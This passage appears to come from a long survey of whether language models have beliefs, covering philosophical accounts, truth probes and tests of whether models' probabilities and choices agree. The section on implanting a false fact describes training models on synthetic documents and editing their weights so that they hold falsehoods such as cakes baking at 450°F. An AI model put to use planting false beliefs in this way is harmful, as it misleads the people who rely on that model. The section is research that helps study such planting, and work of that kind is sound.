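Some representationalists set further conditions on belief. Fodor thought that beliefs must have parts that a thinker can recombine, so that anyone who can think that Canberra is larger than Hobart can also think that Hobart is larger than Canberra. Shevlin mentions an account by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on which contrary evidence makes a believer uncomfortable, and he thinks models are unlikely to meet this condition. But he questions whether a theory built to describe human beliefs should decide whether models have them. A biologist who wants to understand sight in general would say that both insects and vertebrates see, even though they detect light with different kinds of cell.

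Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists. Researchers can record every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain.

### Patterns that fit only partly

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to behave as though it were true. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a belief is a broad pattern of dispositions to think and feel, as well as to act, in certain ways. He describes someone who matches only part of the pattern as in between believing and not believing.

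Here is how the assistant might compare with a person who believes that Canberra is the capital.

| What a believer tends to do | The assistant |
|---|---|
| Answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital | Does this |
| Act on the fact when nobody names the city | Did this when it booked the flight |
| Draw conclusions, such as where to find the federal parliament | Probably, but models sometimes fail to use facts they have |
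| Feel surprised on hearing that the capital is Sydney | May write that it is surprised; whether it feels anything is unknown |
| Remember, if the capital moves, that it has moved | Until the conversation ends, unless it saves a note |

A dispositionalist could say that the assistant believes it in most of the ways that matter to a traveller, and that no further verdict is needed. Similar cases occur in people. Shevlin discusses Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet often don't work out who did it or why, or fit the claim into the rest of what they think. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes assessing beliefs on several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others in reasoning and how much emotion it carries. A model could score high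 on combining states in reasoning and low on emotion.

### The case against any beliefs at all

Shanahan denies that a bare model has beliefs, even if its answers are reliable. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire". A reader sees a fact about the world and a fact about a novel, but the model performs the same operation both times, so Shanahan concludes that it has no notion of truth.

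Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. A bare model can't check its words against the world, so however good its answers are, it stores the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital only as an encyclopedia does. He thinks post-training doesn't change this, because the model still produces likely words, now skewed towards those that raters approve of.

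In 2022 he didn't think that giving the system more equipment was enough either. If the system consults Wikipedia, its language model is still predicting sequences. If it processes images, it may output "dog" because the photograph shows a kennel. He was equally cautious about SayCan, a system in which a language model suggested actions for a household robot, because the robot used language in so few ways.

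In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the related argument that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. A model learns which sequence is likely to follow another without knowing that one is a question and the other its answer. If they are right, the assistant didn't even say that Canberra is the capital, let alone believe it.

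Shevlin's answer to arguments of this kind draws on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of describing the same system. We can describe how people sense temperature as nerve cells firing, as a comparison between signals for warm and cold, or as a way of telling whether the surroundings are too hot. All of these descriptions can be true at once. Likewise, saying that a model predicts the next token doesn't rule out saying that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. This removes an objection to attributing beliefs to the model but gives no reason to attribute them, since describing an atlas as ink on paper doesn't rule out its having beliefs either.

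In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets wording that suggested a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. He says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. In his view, the word originally applies to situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. We can ask a person to go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't go and look. The word needs fewer qualifications as a chatbot gains vision, web search, the ability to run code, or a body.

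The travel assistant is well above the bottom of that scale. Suppose it finds no flights to Canberra on the right day, sees that a bus runs there from Sydney airport, and books the bus instead. It has found something out and changed what it does. A coding agent does the same when it rewrites a program after a failed test. These systems still deal mostly with text rather than physical objects, but some of that text is now information from outside the model, which it did not write and could not have predicted from its training alone.

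Goldstein and Levinstein also question the premise that a model trained on text has no evidence about anything else. Scientists use patterns they can see to infer that things too small to see exist. A capable enough system could likewise form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the text it reads. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that there is little direct evidence that models do this explicitly.

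Memory complicates the other half of Shanahan's condition, the ability to revise beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that you don't believe something if you are unable to change your mind about it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to change its mind. They reply that it can still learn within a conversation. If a user shows the assistant convincing news that Australia has moved its capital to Melbourne, the assistant's activations will reflect the change and it may make bookings based on it. The next conversation starts from the same weights, which still encode Canberra as the capital. Some assistants can save notes for later, but Shevlin points out that such memories are usually tied to one user's account. So the assistant may have short-lived beliefs that respond to evidence and long-lived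 ones that don't, whereas in people the two are normally connected.

### Going whole hog, or avoiding the word

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what anyone can observe, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They reject the practice of starting from a theory of belief and checking whether models satisfy it. They argue that abilities like these belong to a connected network, so that to answer a question about Australia, you have to understand it and have some view of the answer. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent that believes, wants and wonders about things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as describing it as "on par with humans".

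Much depends on the opening observation. A sceptic will grant that the assistant produced words the user could treat as an answer, but not that it answered in the sense that requires understanding. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that people's judgements about chatbots rest on anthropomorphic assumptions, and agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories build in such assumptions, so a model's failure to meet them may show only that it isn't human. The booking helps their case a little, because "it bought a ticket to Canberra" is harder to treat as a reader's interpretation than "it answered".

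David Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whatever else is true of it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that this is the same as the interpretationist's definition of belief, except that Chalmers offers it as a stipulation and not as a theory. An interpretationist would therefore say that the assistant's quasi-belief about Canberra is a belief, and a representationalist would want to examine the model's internals before deciding, but both can use the term. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that current models have quasi-beliefs. He accepts that they are inconsistent on some subjects but thinks they are consistent enough on others. The term can mislead because it sounds like it means a fake belief,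 a conclusion Chalmers deliberately avoids.

Others mean even less by "belief". In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue from January 2026, a speaker uses the word for the probabilities a model reports in medical decisions. The audience keeps objecting until she calls them "pseudo-probability vectors" instead. In decision theory, a belief is often just a probability distribution, but the distribution a model reports may differ from the one its choices imply.

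Shevlin's proposal falls between Chalmers's caution and the "whole hog" view. He compares three ways of seeing a model, as a mindless machine, as a role-player whose beliefs are as fictional as Hamlet's, or as a minimal cognitive agent with beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. The role-play view handles some cases well. When Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine, it announced that it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie, but nobody should conclude that it had beliefs about its clothes. However, an actor can play Hamlet convincingly because the actor has real beliefs about how Hamlet would behave. Shevlin doubts that anything less than real beliefs explains how assistants take in new information and keep to their goals, so he leans towards the minimal agent. He sets aside whether models are conscious and whether their states have content in any demanding sense, and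 acknowledges that readers who think belief requires either will find his argument incomplete.

Experiments can find out most of what representationalists and interpretationists would want to know about the assistant, though they won't convert a committed representationalist into an interpretationist. They can test whether an internal state represents Canberra as the capital and causes both the answer and the booking. They can also test whether attributing the belief predicts what the assistant will do in situations unlike those in its training text, and whether it predicts this better than the mere association between "Canberra" and "capital" does. Finally, they can test whether the belief lasts when the user insists on Sydney or when a new conversation begins.

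## Is there an internal state that works like a belief?

If the travel assistant has an internal state behind both its answer and its booking, that state concerns a single fact about Canberra. Most researchers have looked for something more general, a pattern of activations that marks a statement as true whatever its subject. Such a pattern might distinguish the flat earth a model describes in a story from the round earth it takes to be real.

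### How a truth probe works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, developed two influential versions of the truth probe. Marks and Tegmark's is the simpler one. They applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models in five steps:

1. Collect simple statements whose truth the model very likely knows, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".
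2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at the final full stop, in one of the middle layers.
3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a candidate "truth direction".
4. Use this direction to classify statements on topics that the probe wasn't trained on.
5. Add the direction to the model's activations for a false statement, or subtract it for a true one, and see whether the output changes.

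Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the activations for true statements average (2, 1) and those for false statements average (−2, −1), the direction is the difference, (4, 2). A new statement with activations (1, −1) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−2), converts this to 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

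The probes did well on new topics. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two topics have little in common except that both include true and false statements.

To measure the effect of the fifth step, Marks and Tegmark had the model label statements TRUE or FALSE and recorded D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the effect of the edit is

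(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the edit made the model call false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In an invented example, if D averaged 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raised the second average to 0.59, the effect would be 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. The measured effect in the 13-billion-weight model was also 0.85, using a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations. The reverse edit, which made true statements look false, had an effect of 0.97.

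A logistic regression probe trained on the same data classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But pushing the activations along its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, so the probe probably relied partly on patterns that have little influence on the model's answer.

Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that would work even if nobody knew the right answers. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained the probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The training minimised

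(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

The method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. Most were not misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. This suggests that the activations can contain a right answer that the model doesn't give. However, consistency alone can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers reported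 whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why predicting text might produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A web page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia is more likely than most to get the next fact wrong too, so a model that detects the first error can better predict the rest of the page. A very small model trained on data with this property first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. But if large models learn the direction in the same way, it may partly represent what a reliable source would write.

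### Truth, likelihood and popularity

Truth probes must use something besides how likely a sentence is as text. Negated statements are a good test of this because their likely continuations are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight Llama model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements in data where likely statements tended to be false.

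The evidence from changing activations is less clear. Pushing the 13-billion-weight model along the direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on its TRUE and FALSE labels. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain these effects. They ran the test on ordinary statements about Spanish words, where truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.95. Some of the truth direction's effect could therefore have come from making a statement seem more or less likely.

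The possibility that probes detect popularity rather than truth is harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers have to train probes on settled, uncontroversial facts because they need to know the right labels. But most Westerners believe those facts, and anyone can verify them online, so a probe that detected widely believed or easily verifiable statements would also classify the training examples correctly. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate these properties from truth.

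One reply is that common misconceptions can help show whether a probe tracks truth or popularity. If a probe classifies the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck as false, it isn't simply tracking what people repeat. But the model might have learned from its training text that experts reject the claim, so the probe could be tracking expert acceptance rather than truth. This may be less of a problem for showing that the model has beliefs than for showing that the probe tracks truth, because people also base many beliefs on what experts accept.

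### Four standards

The four requirements mentioned earlier for an internal state to count as a belief come from Herrmann and Levinstein. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | How a representation of Canberra as the capital could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Canberra is the capital" as false |
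| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | It marks both "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" as true |
| Uniformity | The same pattern represents truth in different subjects | The pattern works for capitals but not for arithmetic |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Changing it affects neither the answer nor the booking |

The accuracy requirement needs some justification, since beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify mistakes only later. True beliefs should also help explain why the model does its tasks well.

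They admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for every subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on capital cities to find out what it believes about medicine.

Use is the hardest standard to test. In one example, a user is going out in the rain and must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Researchers alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. In general, though, how the model should be expected to respond to such a change depends on its goals, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

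### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Probes have often failed the coherence standard on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested an early type of truth probe, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, that was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated versions of the facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probe on some negated sentences. Such a probe might mark both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false, so we could learn little from it about what the model believes about penguins.

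Bürger and colleagues later found that models represent truth along two directions, as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recounts. One is a general truth direction, g. The other, s, reverses when the statement contains "not". In a simplified version, g and s are at right angles and equally strong. True ordinary statements then lie along g + s and true negated ones along g − s. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns g + s, and it gives a true negated statement a score of

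(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|² = 0,

which is no better than a guess. If its training data include both kinds of statement equally, s cancels out and the probe learns g.

This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles in one layer of the 13-billion-weight model but aligned in later layers. Larger models also had more general truth directions. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-weight model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-weight model. Negation therefore seems to be a problem mainly for smaller models and for probes trained on narrow data. However, this simplified account doesn't explain why some training on negated sentences failed to help the early probes.

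Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes' classifications of a statement depend on the sentences before it. This is appropriate when those sentences provide evidence, but the classifications also often changed with context irrelevant to the statement's truth, which is another problem for coherence.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

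A model should not count "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, because both names are invented. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) used statements like this to test probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even when the researchers added a method for recognising uncertain cases.

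Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question what a probe's score means. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't read the model's activations. The true-or-false labels can be misleading too. "Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model that never learned where Bissau is has no reason to represent the statement as false.

They therefore trained separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined the results into three probabilities. Their probe also examined every token, since the last one isn't always the most important. It transferred to new subjects better than the other probes. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions they covered, where a single axis would score 1 and two fully independent directions would score 2.

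These results are evidence against a single scale running from false to true, but not against belief. Someone who has never heard of Staakess neither believes nor disbelieves that it is in Marbate, so a believer should have some equivalent of "neither". The two-way probes can still be useful for facts that the model knows, which is all that the accuracy standard requires. It is less certain that the third signal represents a lack of evidence. It might only reflect that the invented names are unfamiliar, since the activations of small Gemma models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A better test would use real cities that the model doesn't know, or open questions about familiar cities.

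### Testing all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the models' activations and on the output of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, as the use standard requires. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across topics.

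Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence across the models. They measured it using probes whose scores they had calibrated to work as probabilities, and by testing probes on data sets the probes had not been trained on. They found the results for single attention heads particularly encouraging, and concluded that models can have beliefs according to some theories that define a belief by what it does.

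Moderate coherence is compatible with belief, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly consistent either. But coherence is also the standard that best separates a belief about the world from a reaction to wording, and the strong imitation claim predicts that answers will change when the wording does. The uniformity result is also limited, because a probe trained on varied data is likely to find a direction the subjects have in common, but the model may not rely on it in all of them.

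### Belief or acceptance

Even a state that met all four standards might not be a belief. Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede point out in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that people can accept a claim without believing it. For example, a defence lawyer might privately doubt her client's innocence but take it for granted throughout the trial. What she accepts is consistent and guides what she does in court. The difference shows up outside the trial, because acceptance depends on the practical situation, whereas belief is supposed to stay the same across situations and respond to evidence.

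Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to tell the two apart. Researchers would need to vary the evidence and the stakes, and observe what the model does. They compare this to research on electric fish. Scientists who applied electrical signals to a fish's whole body missed a mechanism that filters the narrower signals produced by prey. The scientists discovered this mechanism only after studying how the fish hunt.

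Herrmann and Levinstein concentrated on activations because models showed little behaviour to study. They wrote in 2024 that models don't plan far ahead and have few ways to affect the world. That reason is weaker now that AI agents book travel and write software. But behaviour can also mislead, since developers could train a model to act as if a claim were true while its activations still represented it as false. Friedman and Duede accept that research on activations can be valuable. The best reply to their objection is to study activations and behaviour together.

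### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe new claims, most of them false. One claim they gave Llama 3.3 70B was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Because the researchers chose the claim, they could compare what the model did with what it would do if it believed the truth.

They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the conversation). The second edited the weights associated with particular facts. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then measured three aspects of what they call belief depth:

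- For generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the claim should allow for hotter ovens in all three.
- For robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against it for four turns.
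- For internal representation, they applied truth probes to the implanted claim and to the fact it replaced.

Editing the model's weights usually failed to produce a consistent belief. Prompting led the model to apply the claim more broadly, but it often dropped the claim when challenged. Training on documents usually led the model to both apply the claim and defend it. The model also used the claim in tasks that looked very different from the documents, such as writing oven software, which is evidence that it wasn't merely repeating them.

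The prompting results support Friedman and Duede. Standard truth probes usually classified a prompted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, even though the model often gave up the falsehood under pressure. The probes detected something closer to acceptance than to lasting belief, and only the behavioural tests showed the difference.

Slocum and colleagues also designed a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they hadn't implanted for comparison. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If the model represented an implanted falsehood just like ordinary knowledge, the probe should fail to classify it as false. The table shows how facts from the synthetic documents did on the challenges and on this probe.

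| Type of false fact | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event that contradicts the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held up | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up | Detected them |
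| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected them |

The false law of gravity is an example of a brittle belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified it as false. It isn't quite accurate to say either that the model believes the law or that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel's account would treat a person who fits only part of the pattern for a belief in the same way.

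False beliefs about the later events were the easiest to implant, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. The researchers had also chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which these events didn't happen, often seemed more plausible to the model from the start. The beliefs about earlier events are better evidence, because the new documents had to override something the model had learned.

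More reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six false facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and prompted the model to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Conclusions reached early in the reasoning rarely changed. This could be the result of a firm belief or of a tendency to continue whatever the model has already written.

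The stricter probe can detect an implanted fact for reasons unrelated to disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations, which might mean the model treated some implanted facts as suppositions. But the probe also relied on features for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The model may have believed a claim and still represented it differently because of the style of the documents it learned the claim from.

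## Does attributing beliefs to a model predict what it will do?

Interpretationists would look for a model's beliefs in its behaviour rather than its activations. If a model believes that an event is 60% likely, this should show in its answers to related questions, the bets it accepts and the decisions it recommends. Many experiments have found that these are inconsistent with each other.

### Probabilities that do not add up

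Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and a 30% chance of cold, dry weather should put the chance of rain or cold at 70%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models follow rules of this kind. It used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, and asked for each probability separately. All four models broke the rules in much the same way as people do.

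Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation first proposed for people, in which a prior expectation pulls every estimate towards 50%. Suppose it moves each estimate a fifth of the way. The 40% becomes 42%, the 30% becomes 34% and the 70% becomes 66%. The first two now add up to 76%, 10 points more than the third, although the original estimates were coherent. Incoherent answers could therefore come from coherent beliefs, but they don't establish that the model has such beliefs, because a model that answered 50% to everything would deviate in a similar pattern.

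The larger models in each family deviated less, and some recent models are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on questions where the answer depends on something they have to infer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a news source being careful, and a probability to its report being true of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9.

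Potash also reworded some questions to see whether the remaining errors were random. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's persisted. All seven models were nearly coherent on invented scenarios that stated every probability and so required only arithmetic. The worst errors came on claims with several linked parts.

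Coherence is easier within a single conversation, where a model can read its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that probabilities collected from separate conversations were frequently incoherent.

### Refusing a good bet

Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely, then turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The expected value of accepting is

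0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points,

and declining earns nothing. Accepting is better on average whenever the event's probability is above one third. The model might be averse to risk, but to justify refusing, it would have to count a lost point as at least three times as bad as a gained point is good. Otherwise, its refusal suggests that the 60% isn't the probability it acts on.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave seven models a similar test using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model's bets were consistent with its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often bet against their own confidence in a majority of cases.

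The models mostly understood how to bet. When the market put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 25% or 75%, six of the seven always bet on the right side. Deferring to the market doesn't easily explain the results either. A model that estimated 60% and saw a market price of 30% might compromise on 45%, but that is still above the market price, so it should bet that the event will happen. The bets weren't random, since the models usually chose the same side under two different betting goals. They may have formed a new estimate when they saw the price.

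Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool for trivia questions, to use only if they were unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others across the experiments. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models often described their uncertainty accurately but behaved as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe.

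In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller mismatch in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's diagnoses used information that its 30% estimate left out. The researchers found such information for every combination of model and medical task. Considering the diagnosis as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

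### Choices that change with the wording

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interests against those of a group. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time with one wording and 68.8% with the other. This difference doesn't show that the models' beliefs changed, because a wording that emphasises personal risk may change what a model tries to achieve while its expectations stay the same.

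Extra information doesn't reliably remove such effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes choices worded as either gains or losses, with cards of further information that the models could read. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the wording still affected the choice in 10 and had little or no effect in 2. Results for the other 6 were inconclusive. None of these models reasoned before answering, and the paper cites a finding by Ge and others that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

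### One number behind 16 answers

Any single answer may be a poor measure of what a model believes, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore asked whether one hidden number could account for many different answers about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

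- In kidney disease screening, the model reads a real patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, the model reads a transcript of a game between AI models. The unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
- In scientific forecasting, the model reads about two conditions in a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the first produced a higher average response.

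The models answered 16 questions about every case. These are the ones about kidney disease.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Rough likelihood | 2 | Choose from five options between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
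| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |

Someone who wants the best average result would take the same action in each of the last three examples, so comparing them separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes.

Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief about a case by a number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question j, the probability P that the model answers yes is given by

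ln(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z / (1 − z)).

Because βⱼ is always positive, a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. When βⱼ is large, the answer switches sharply from no to yes as z rises. αⱼ and βⱼ determine the threshold, the value of z at which the two answers are equally likely. Both αⱼ and βⱼ are fixed across cases, while z is the same for every question about a given case. The probability that the model reports sets the scale of z but can vary randomly around z.

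The formula offers another explanation for the refused bet. Suppose that α is −1.4 and β is 2, which puts the threshold at 0.67. A model would then accept the bet 36% of the time if its degree of belief were 0.6, and 95% of the time if it were 0.9. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third, so the model's threshold is too high. But its choices still depend on its degree of belief, and an observer who knew its threshold could predict them.

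### How well the number predicts

For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases and used the rest to estimate the formula's parameters. For the cases they had set aside, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers other than yes or no. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5.

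The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices tended to follow z, but loosely, whereas the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed threshold. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made no detectable difference to the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder by predicting types of decision that they hadn't used to fit the formula. They replaced the separate parameters for each question with shared ones:

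ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))],

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They fitted this to two of the three ways of wording a decision and predicted the third, and did the same with the three domains. They also combined the two tests, predicting an unfamiliar wording in an unfamiliar domain. For the strongest models, the predictions distinguished yes from no almost perfectly and still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For the weaker ones, they became much less accurate.

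These results partly reverse those of the betting experiments. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The strongest of three models examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, also came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Pal and colleagues tested older models and showed them a market price before they bet, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

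### How reasoning changes the estimate

A model's degree of belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times.

The model's probabilities for a case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. Typically, differences between pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers about a case. In a larger version of the experiment, the model answered all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better.

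So the model's weights and the case details don't fully determine its estimate. This resembles a person whose opinion depends on which considerations came to mind. But a system that only continued the text in a matching tone would also give a high probability after an argument that a player was probably a werewolf, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Size, training and consistency

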